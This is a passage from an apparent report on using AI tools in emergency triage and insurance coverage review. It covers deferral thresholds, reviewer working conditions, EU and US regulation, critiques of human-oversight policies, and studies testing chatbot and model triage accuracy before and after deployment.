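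Writing a reason for each of 200 patients a day would also take 67 minutes of nursing time, at 20 seconds each, and nurses would probably start pasting in the same phrase. A department could require reasons only when the nurse's initial triage level differs from the tool's. It could also ask for a specific fact instead of a written explanation. For example, an insurance reviewer might have to select the page that shows a criterion is not met. She could not do this for the hip-fracture patient if the only problem was an unreadable letter.

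### Selective deferral

The remedies so far assume that a person looks at every case. With selective deferral, the system decides only the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. The approve-or-refer systems that insurers use are a one-sided form of this, since they may approve a case on their own but not refuse one. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research suggesting that models working on medical text can diagnose more reliably when they are allowed to abstain from uncertain cases.

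Whether to pass on a case depends on the person as well as the system. Let p_s be the probability that the system is wrong about this case and p_r the probability that the reviewer would be wrong. Let C be the cost of an error, which for simplicity is the same whoever makes it, and T the cost of the reviewer's time. The system should pass the case on when

p_s × C > p_r × C + T

The left side is the expected loss from letting the system decide, and the right side is the expected loss from asking the reviewer. If the system and the reviewer make different kinds of errors, each side needs its own value for the loss per error.

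In an invented example, a general practice uses software to direct patients to a pharmacy or a doctor. Review takes five minutes, and a reviewer is wrong 4% of the time. The practice counts the harm from an average error as equal to 500 minutes of review. The expected loss from reviewing a case is then 0.04 × 500 + 5 = 25 minutes, so the software should send a reviewer any case in which its own chance of error exceeds 25 / 500, or 5%.

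| Cost of an error | Expected cost of review | Pass the case on if the system's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 14% |
| 500 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 200 + 5 = 205 | 4.1% |

As the stakes rise, the reviewer's time matters less and the cut-off approaches her own error rate. Sore throat and chest pain therefore need different cut-offs.

Suppose the practice receives 1,000 requests and each error costs 500. The software has a 2% chance of error on each of 800 requests and a 12% chance on each of the other 200. If it decides them all, it makes 16 + 24 = 40 errors, which cost 20,000. If reviewers decide them all, they also make 40 errors, and their time adds 5,000, for a total of 25,000. If the software decides the 800 and reviewers decide the 200, the software makes 16 errors and the reviewers make 8. Those 24 errors cost 12,000, and the reviewers' time brings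 the total to 13,000.

This gain depends on the reviewer being more accurate than the software on the cases she receives. If she were wrong on 15% of the difficult requests, reviewing one would cost 0.15 × 500 + 5 = 80, compared with 60 for leaving it to the software. A system's uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to refer a case, because people may find the case just as hard.

The rule fails when the system reports a low chance of error for requests it often gets wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 800 apparently easy requests come from older people who are confused, and that the online form doesn't capture their confusion. The software still reports a 2% chance of error for them, but the true figure is 30%. It keeps all 100 and sends 30 to the wrong place. Total errors rise to 14 + 30 + 8 = 52, and the cost rises to 27,000, which is more than if staff had reviewed every request. Moving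 the cut-off can't separate these 100 patients from the other 700, because they have the same reported risk.

Language models may be particularly prone to understating their uncertainty. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes research by Succi and colleagues in which models settled on one diagnosis too early, whereas clinicians kept several possibilities open until they had more information. A model that has stopped considering alternatives may report little uncertainty.

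The practice needs some safeguards that do not depend on the confidence score. It could send to a person every request that lacks a key fact, or every request from a group for which the software has little data. Staff could also review a random sample of the requests the software handles itself, without seeing its answers. In the example, a 5% sample of the 800 would contain 40 requests and on average about two of the 44 errors, so the practice would need to keep sampling for some time before it noticed a pattern.

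Random cases could also change what reviewers expect. In the Anterior data described earlier, nurses would approve only 5% of the requests that the software escalated. If the insurer mixed in 400 requests that the software had approved, without marking them, the nurses would approve about 13% of the total. The software's approvals could take effect before this check, so that no patient had to wait for it. The check would add 10% to the review work.

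### The working conditions that review needs

Reviewers need enough time to check each case, even when the screen is well designed. Physicians in the Everett trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, while triage nurses in China complete the whole assessment in three to five minutes. An insurer can calculate how many reviewers it needs from the number of cases and the time each one takes. If a clinical review takes 25 minutes, a reviewer with seven working hours can complete about 16 a day. A target of 60 a day would leave seven minutes per case, and the reviewer would have to skip most of the checking.

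The reviewer also needs the original evidence on the same screen, including the parts the software could not use, because a summary may omit them. The full record can be very long, so links from each finding to its source save time, but the reviewer also needs to be able to search the rest and see which pages the software failed to read.

Reviewers must have the authority to change the result. Australian aged-care assessors cannot correct a funding level they disagree with, however well their screen is designed. Formal authority to override is of limited use if reviewers can be penalised for using it, as they could under the reported naviHealth target. Managers can check reviewers' work by comparing a sample of both acceptances and overrides with the original evidence. Judging reviewers by their override rate would push them towards agreement, and requiring a minimum number of overrides would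 push some of them to reject correct advice.

Feedback on outcomes might help, but reviewers may not learn from it unaided. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Its experiments were much simpler than clinical work, because participants had only two options for each patient and saw little besides the AI's classification and the result. Still, a hospital that sends nurses past outcomes should not assume that they will adjust their trust in the AI correctly.

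Much of the support for these conditions comes from reasoning rather than trials. Interruptions made no difference in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, and holding pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier's study. A reviewer with adequate time and authority can catch an error, but she may still defer to the AI.

### Two illustrative screens

The following triage screen is an invented illustration for the 74-year-old man. It has not been through any trial.

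| Stage | What the nurse sees or does |
|---|---|
| Before any advice | The screen asks whether the patient or a companion reports new confusion. She answers yes and enters level 2. |
| The tool's suggestion | Level 3, based on a 4.6% risk of critical care. Level 2 starts at 5%. |
| What the tool lacked | It calculated the risk from vital signs and age, without the answer about confusion. |
| Record on similar patients | Right for 14 of the last 20. |
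| Her choices | Keep level 2 or change to level 3. Either takes one click and one deciding fact. |
| If she is called away | The more urgent level stands until someone resolves the difference. |

The question about confusion may matter more than the rest of the screen, because without it the nurse and the tool could both choose level 3, with no disagreement to alert her. However, defaulting to the more urgent level increases over-triage whenever the department is busy and nurses leave differences unresolved.

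An eligibility screen for the hip-fracture patient (also invented) would list the five criteria with the relevant page beside each, but no overall recommendation. For the criterion of three hours of therapy a day, it would display "not found" and open the unreadable fax beside it. The reviewer would first record her own view of each criterion. She could then approve the request, ask the hospital for a readable copy, or refuse, and the buttons for these choices would be the same size. The refuse button would work only after she had opened every page that the software could not read and selected the page showing that the patient failed a criterion. To approve, she would also have to select a page for each criterion, so that she would not be tempted to approve just to save effort.

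### Legal duties that shape the design

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of these features legal requirements for high-risk uses, which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. It also includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching ambulances or triage emergency patients. For private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer's tool for approving individual treatments may fall outside it.

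Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

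The evidence above suggests that awareness is a weak standard. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had learned to evaluate a language model's answers critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. In *AI Watchdog*, briefing people in advance about manipulative tactics did not significantly reduce how often they complied. A developer could claim to have met the duty by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but a regulator has grounds to ask for more because oversight is also required to be effective.

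These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

American law affects design through an exemption from medical device regulation. Congress exempted some decision support software for health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically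 appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions, which probably includes many emergency triage tools, generally remains outside the exemption because a clinician would have little time to check the basis for its recommendations.

The exemption gives developers a reason to display the evidence behind a recommendation, but it does not require proof that clinicians use that evidence well. Citations can even make wrong advice more persuasive. The same statute excludes administrative software at healthcare facilities, including software that determines eligibility for benefits. An insurer's coverage tool is therefore usually subject to the rules on refusing coverage rather than to FDA regulation.

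### Whether oversight rules excuse faulty tools

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that restrict automated decisions or require a person to oversee them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse. People mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, he argues, because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then legitimise faulty tools, since an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. They also shift blame onto that person. If the man with confusion deteriorates in the waiting room, the hospital can say that the nurse confirmed level 3, and the developer can say that its product only advised her.

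Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts the tool. The public could then review that justification.

One reply is that human discretion protects people whose circumstances no rule foresaw. Australia's aged-care tool repeatedly failed to identify urgent cases of motor neurone disease, and the Ombudsman wants officials to be able to correct such results. Green's argument is compatible with that power, but he objects to treating it as a sufficient safeguard, which would leave the tool in use and patients unprotected from any error that officials missed.

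Another reply is that people can become better at overseeing software. Physicians' scores rose in the traffic-light trial, and Wang's participants made better decisions when they saw the AI's record on similar cases. These results are evidence against the claim that oversight cannot work, but so far they come only from small studies of artificial decisions. Several plausible remedies, including written replies and overall accuracy figures, had no detectable effect, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

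The demand does harm if it delays a useful tool. In the studies cited earlier, nurses working without software assigned the right urgency level 59% of the time, and their errors harm patients too. A hospital could reasonably adopt an imperfect tool if it had compared the tool with unaided nurses and found that the tool did better.

Other critics accept that the tool may be good but argue that human review makes its results worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in *JAMA*, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the argument that a reviewer adds noise if the AI consistently outperforms people, since clinicians may reject correct advice and accept wrong advice that fits their existing beliefs. In the Everett trial, neither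 group of physicians outscored the AI alone.

That argument is strongest where the person and the software have the same information, as they did in that trial, and weaker for a triage nurse who can see the patient. Review also serves a purpose besides accuracy, since a patient whose rehabilitation an insurer refuses may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision. On Green's argument, the executives who chose the tool should have to answer for it along with the clinician who signed the letter.

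## Testing a system before it is used on patients

A hospital or insurer can test a tool in stages, beginning with old records and written cases, where mistakes harm nobody. Later stages involve real users, patients and staff. They are closer to ordinary use but cost more, so it makes sense to drop a weak tool early.

### Past records

The first test is to run the tool on past cases with known outcomes. A hospital should use its own records for this, even if the developer has published good results from elsewhere, because patients and triage habits differ between sites. The records should also be more recent than the tool's training data, to show whether the tool still works after changes in practice.

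Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested models on patients from later years and from a different hospital. They trained the models on 10,000 Boston patients from 2014–16 and tested them on 1,000 from 2017–19. In Korea, they trained on 689 patients from one hospital and tested on 580 from another. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, matched the reference triage level for 56% of the later Boston patients and 47% of those at the second Korean hospital. GPT-4o matched it for 68% and 72% when the researchers showed it 40 similar past cases before each new one. They did not test the models on other patients from the first Korean hospital, so the results don't show how much accuracy a model loses when it is used at a different hospital.

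Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Without any past cases to consult, GPT-4o matched the reference level in 79% of teaching cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook, but in only 57% of the Boston cases and 52% of the Korean ones. Real triage records often lack the facts needed to reach a clear answer, which teaching cases include. The reference levels also differ in quality, since the Boston levels are nurses' original ratings, while three experts re-labelled the Korean records.

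A service needs results at the threshold it plans to use. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.894 for the Mount Sinai model described earlier, which predicts who will need a bed. That model's results vary greatly with the threshold.

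| Threshold (predicted chance of admission) | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.3% | 34.9% | 64.7% |
| 30% | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| 70% | 21.2% | 88.4% | 84.1% |

Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 50%, where the model misses more than half of the admissions. Most patients in the test went home, so a program that predicted no admissions would have been right 81% of the time. If a hospital used the model to choose patients for urgent care and picked the threshold with the best accuracy, it would be accepting a very high rate of misses.

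### How many records a test needs

The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of emergencies in the sample, not on the total number of visits. If the expected sensitivity is p and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval that extends d on either side, the number of emergencies it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points, a hospital needs to test the tool on about 384 emergencies (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). If 3% of visits are emergencies, the test needs about 12,800 visits. If the tool then detects 90% of the emergencies, its true sensitivity is probably between 87% and 93%.

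| Aim | Emergencies needed | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, within 3 points | 384 | 12,800 |
| All patients, within 6 points | 96 | 3,200 |
| A group making up 5% of visits, within 3 points | 384 | 256,000 |
| The same group, within 6 points | 96 | 64,000 |

(The last two rows assume that emergencies are as common in the group as among other patients.)

A department with 60,000 visits a year would need more than four years of records to reach the three-point margin for the smaller group. It could pool records with other hospitals or accept a wider margin. It can't infer much about the group from an overall sensitivity of 90%, because the group contributes only about 19 of the 384 emergencies. The number of emergencies needed also depends on the guess for p. If the true sensitivity is nearer 80%, the hospital needs about 683 emergencies for the same margin, so a low guess is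 safer.

An insurer needs far fewer records, because many of the people who apply qualify. If 60% of requests meet the criteria, a sample of 640 will contain about 384 that do. The insurer can't rely on its past decisions as the reference standard, because some of its refusals were mistakes that nobody corrected. Experienced reviewers would have to decide the sampled requests again, without seeing the tool's output or the original decision.

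### Written cases and ChatGPT Health

Past hospital records are of little use for testing a chatbot that people consult at home, because they contain nurses' notes rather than patients' own messages. They may also include too few examples of a rare emergency. Researchers therefore write test cases, agree on how urgent each one is, and compare the tool's answers with their own.

The best-known test of this kind examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. They presented each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the case included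 a remark meant to sway the answer, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Three physicians set the correct triage level for each case using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question. It also had to give a short explanation and a confidence figure.

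ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 33 (52%) of the 64 responses for which D was the only correct answer. These responses came from just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes).

| Emergency | Under-triaged with test results | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
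| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The last row comes from scenarios outside the main set of 60. Including them would reduce the overall rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency among its users, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The 64 responses also came from variants of four texts about two illnesses, so they provide much less information than responses about 64 different patients would.

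Overall, over-triage was more common than under-triage. Among the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency in 25% of responses and underestimated it in 9%. When a case needed only monitoring at home and included no test results, it recommended seeing a doctor 95% of the time.

### How the answer format affects the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test prompt accounts for much of the measured failure. The prompt barred the chatbot from asking questions and required a single-letter answer, restrictions that people don't impose when they use a chatbot. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation "rescues" triage. The researchers have since withdrawn this as a general claim because a second, more careful study did not support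 it.

That study tested six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original cases, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. It compared the original prompt with three alternatives. The first put each case in a patient's words and let the model answer freely. The second kept the original wording but removed the instructions about the answer. The third used the patient's wording but required a single letter. Two language models converted the free answers to letters.

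| Format | Correct answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The original format produced the lowest rate of missed emergencies. The rate was much higher with free answers, but all of those misses were rated C, not anything less urgent. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the scoring models rated these answers C. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

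The two studies are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the format can triple the measured rate of under-triage. But they did not test ChatGPT Health. Their single-letter and free-text results also come from separate answers, so they can't tell whether the advice itself changed or just how it was scored. The fair comparison with the original study is its result for the same four texts without variations, where ChatGPT Health missed one of four emergencies, rather than the 52%.

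The missed case was the asthma attack with test results. All six models sent that patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt. The format was the same, so it can't explain why ChatGPT Health answered C. The asthma case without test results is more ambiguous, because all six models usually rated it below D in every format. The physician who checked the scoring did not agree that D was the only acceptable answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. A service that runs its own test has to settle such disagreements and decide how to score conditional advice before it sees the results.

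### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar four-level scale for 112 written psychiatric cases, 28 at each level. A language model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the trials involved only 28 different emergencies.

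Almost all the wrong answers (763 of 786) recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, which they rated correctly only 20% of the time. Clinicians also found the middle of the scale difficult. Fifty of them rated the cases independently, and two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time on average.

The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A service that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of them. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted those thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy improved without reducing sensitivity to emergencies, though they tested the adjustment only on new descriptions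 of the same cases.

Free-text answers did not increase the number of missed emergencies in this study. When the researchers removed the four levels from the prompt and asked for one sentence of advice that included the timing, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. Asking for a definite time may discourage the conditional plans that were hard to score in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

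This test was easier than real use in one important respect, because each message contained every fact needed for triage. The messages had a median length of 564 words. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops its own health chatbot, and a third is a contractor there.

### Diagnosis and urgency

A test of diagnosis cannot replace a test of triage. A study in *Science* compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians on the records of 76 emergency patients and scored the diagnoses they proposed. The scores are a useful measure of medical reasoning, but they do not show whether the model would have put the patients in the right order of priority.

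The same illness, such as asthma, can be urgent in one patient and not in another. One of ChatGPT Health's ketoacidosis responses described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That response would have scored well on diagnosis but badly on urgency. Conversely, a triage nurse who puts the confused 74-year-old man in level 2 has made the right decision without knowing whether he has an infection, a stroke or a reaction to a drug.

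### Changing the wording

Two patients with the same illness may describe it very differently, so testers also reword cases without changing the medical facts. They should run the original wording several times too, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and those differences would otherwise look like an effect of the rewording.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered patient cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the language more colourful, or making the patient sound unsure. Five language models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The reference standard was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version of each case.

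On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that standard 91.7% of the time and the physicians did so 90.5% of the time. When the cases were rewritten in colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points and that of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 16. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse.

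A rewrite can change the medical meaning by accident, for example by making pain sound more severe. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
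| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians look stable in this table partly because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians' majority decision had not changed. The falls for the models are more informative, since they show models changing their recommendations when most physicians saw no reason to. All five models are now old, so the falls may be larger or smaller for current ones. MedGemma was the least sensitive to rewriting but among the least accurate on the original cases, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

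Lee and colleagues tested whether a patient's sex and race affect the emergency triage levels that language models assign. They took real triage records and inserted every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, leaving everything else unchanged. GPT-4o-mini assigned Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, although their symptoms were identical. When the researchers prompted it to reason step by step, the gap shrank from two-thirds of a level to about a quarter. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, showed no significant differences.

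No model rated white men as the most urgent group. This is the opposite of the pattern in studies of nurses, who more often under-triage patients from ethnic minorities. The researchers suspect that the models' pattern results from efforts to make them less biased. A service therefore can't assume that a tool's bias will be in the same direction as nurses'. It could remove race and sex from the tool's input, but sex matters for some diagnoses, so it would need to check how removing them affects accuracy.

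Ramaswamy and colleagues found that race and gender had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's triage recommendations, but their test was weak. In urgent and emergency cases, the system under-triaged patients in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients. After statistical adjustment, the data were compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage that white patients had. Adding a remark that might sway the recommendation, such as someone playing down the symptoms, had a clearer effect. In cases where two triage levels were acceptable, it raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%.

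### Real users

Tests that use written cases leave out the person who types the question. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) that included such people. The researchers gave members of the public a medical scenario and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. Some participants used a language model, and the others used whatever sources they normally would.

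The models gave accurate advice when they received the scenario directly, but were much less accurate when participants supplied the information. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out facts or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or false information. Ranji adds that some users misread the advice, while some models gave too much weight to a single term or gave different answers to similar descriptions.

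The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario. Someone who is actually ill knows how the pain feels and can answer questions that a script doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or confused. We therefore can't use the study to predict the exact loss of accuracy among real patients. But it shows that a high score on complete messages, like those in the psychiatric test, is a poor guide to how a tool will perform when patients decide what to mention.

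Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model may ask questions and the testers give answers they have written in advance. This would show, for example, whether the model asks about confusion when a patient reports weakness. Repeating the test after each update to the model would be cheaper than repeating a trial with the public, but the test could not show whether patients would understand the questions.

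### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases while staff work without seeing its output. The output therefore can't affect anyone's care, and the hospital can compare it with nurses' unaided decisions on the same patients. A silent trial also reveals practical faults that testing on old records would miss. For example, a blood pressure reading in last year's records may have reached the computer only after the patient left the triage desk. If the tool needs four minutes to produce a triage level and the nurse's whole assessment takes three, its advice will arrive too late.

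Nover and colleagues used a similar design at six emergency departments in New York. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses predicted whether patients would be admitted, across 46,912 visits. The researchers compared these predictions with the model's and with what happened.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 64.8% | 85.7% | 81.6% |
| Model, threshold of 30% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 85.4% |

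Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes the study as one of the largest prospective evaluations of AI in emergency care. At this threshold, the model did better than the nurses on both kinds of error. But its inputs included the nurses' notes and the urgency level they had assigned, which was among its strongest predictors. The study compared nurses' yes-or-no guesses with the predictions of a model that used their assessments, so it does not show how well the model would do without a nurse.

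The researchers also did not test the model in real time, although doing so is a main purpose of a silent trial. They removed 24% of visits from the whole project's records because the patient's age or the written notes were missing. Such patients will still arrive when a tool is in use, and someone has to decide what it should display for them.

A silent trial of a triage tool would let the hospital count the cases where the tool was right and the nurse was wrong, and the cases where the nurse was right and the tool was wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, these were 140 and 40. The tool could therefore correct at most 140 of the nurse's errors, and deferring to it could introduce at most 40 new ones. The trial can't show how often the nurse would accept the tool's advice in the 140 cases or reject it in the 40, because she never sees the advice.

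Before testing a tool whose output is hidden from triage staff, the hospital must decide what to do if the tool flags a patient whom the nurse has sent to the waiting room. Most flags from an unproven tool could be false, and acting on them would take care away from other patients, though ignoring them may feel wrong. One compromise is for a senior clinician outside the triage team to review only the most extreme disagreements. The hospital would then have to analyse those patients separately, since the tool had influenced their care.

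### Simulation with planted errors

A hospital can test how staff respond to the tool's mistakes by having its own nurses use the real screen on simulated patients, with some wrong advice mixed in. The experiments described earlier used this method, but mostly with diagnoses or images. A hospital's version should use triage levels, include interruptions and a waiting queue, and run at the pace of an ordinary shift. Actors or videos would let nurses notice things that a written case has to spell out.

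The hospital can use real mistakes the tool made in the silent trial instead of inventing them. The mistakes it selects should include triage levels that were too low, triage levels that were too high, and missing warnings.

In an invented example, 24 nurses each assess 40 patients, and the tool is wrong about four of them. Half the nurses see the wrong triage level for patient 7 and half see the right one, and the hospital does the same for other patients. Each of these cases appears with both right and wrong advice, so a difference in the results can't be due to the wrong advice falling on harder cases. A third group of nurses who see no advice would provide the unaided baseline that the trial in Pakistan lacked.

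The 24 nurses receive 96 pieces of wrong advice in total. If they accept half, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, and somewhat more because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. A sample of this size is enough to detect a serious problem but not to distinguish an acceptance rate of 45% from one of 50%.

In this simulation, 10% of the advice is wrong. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time in practice, nurses may be more alert in the simulation than they would be at work. A simulation with a 2% error rate would need 4,800 assessments to produce the same 96 errors, or 200 per nurse. At four minutes each, these would take each nurse more than 13 hours instead of under three. Most hospitals would have to use the higher error rate in the simulation and treat the result as a minimum for how often nurses might defer to the tool.

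The hospital should decide beforehand what result would stop the launch. For instance, it might postpone the launch if nurses accepted more than a fifth of the tool's dangerously low urgency levels, then change the screen and test again. Without such a rule, managers who have already paid for the tool will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

An insurer could run the same kind of test with requests for treatment. It might place the hip-fracture patient's file, with its unreadable fax and the suggested refusal, among the 16 that a reviewer handles in a day. The computer would record both her decision and whether she opened the fax, because if she approved the request without opening it, she would have reached the right answer by luck.

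An afternoon's simulation is too short to build the trust that comes from months of correct advice, so a nurse who rejects every planted error in the first week might accept the same errors a year later.

### Reporting guidelines

A hospital that relies on someone else's tests needs to know exactly what the testers did. Weilnhammer and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline that lists what a paper should describe, including the version of the model, the exact prompts and the people who set the reference labels. They marked its item on user interaction as not applicable because nobody was using the chatbots in a real service.

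DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the next stage, when clinicians first use a system on a small scale with real patients. It asks researchers to describe the patients, the users and their training, which version of the system ran, what information went into it, and how its output fitted into the clinic's work. They should also report malfunctions, risks to patients, and any changes they made to the system during the study.

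Under the DECIDE-AI guideline, researchers should also report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, and whether its advice changed their minds. These results give a hospital some evidence about automation bias, which sensitivity and specificity can't provide. The guideline sets no minimum for safety or accuracy, so a study can follow every item on the checklist and still describe a tool that is too unsafe or inaccurate for any hospital to buy.

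## Measuring a system once it is in use

A hospital can measure how nurses and a tool perform together over months of ordinary shifts only after launch. By then the tool is also influencing the care of the patients whose results the hospital must use to judge it.

### A before-and-after study in three emergency departments

The most detailed evidence on a triage tool in routine use comes from the three American emergency departments that tried TriageGO. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) covered 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department adopted it. The nurse saw a suggested triage level with a short explanation, stated whether she agreed, and entered her own level.

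Before the launch, nurses gave a high-urgency level to 78.8% of the patients who later needed intensive care or died in hospital. Afterwards they did so for 83.1%, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth. They became no better at recognising patients who needed emergency surgery.

The overall distribution of levels changed much more, as figures from Levin and colleagues show (the top row is calculated from the other two).

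| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses recognised more of the critical patients while giving a high level to a smaller share of all patients, so the gain didn't come simply from rating everyone as more urgent. After the launch, they put 32,300 patients in levels 4 and 5, about 10,500 more than if the old share had continued. The sensitivity of 83.1% can't show whether these additional low ratings were safe, because a critical patient put in level 3 counts as the same kind of miss as one put in level 5, who may go to an area meant for minor problems.

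The median stay in the departments also fell from 311 minutes to 292. The researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. According to Jikguard, high-urgency patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

The main weakness is the comparison over time. The departments launched the tool on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. In a department that started in May, the 180 days before launch began in late November, so the study compares a winter without the tool to a summer with it. For the earliest launch, that winter was the second of the Covid-19 pandemic. Statistical adjustment can allow for recorded differences, such as patients' ages, but not for everything that changes in a hospital between seasons.

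A tool can easily get credit for other changes. Visits rose by 9.6%, and Levin and colleagues attribute the increase to the capacity that faster flow created. But in their own model of a full department, total hours of care stay constant, so a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients. Some of the increase probably had another cause, such as patients returning to hospitals after the pandemic.

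The extra visits brought in $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was additional operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. The hospital earns the money by treating more patients, whether or not the nurses rated them correctly. Managers who tracked only revenue and length of stay would not detect under-triage.

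### What a high agreement rate means

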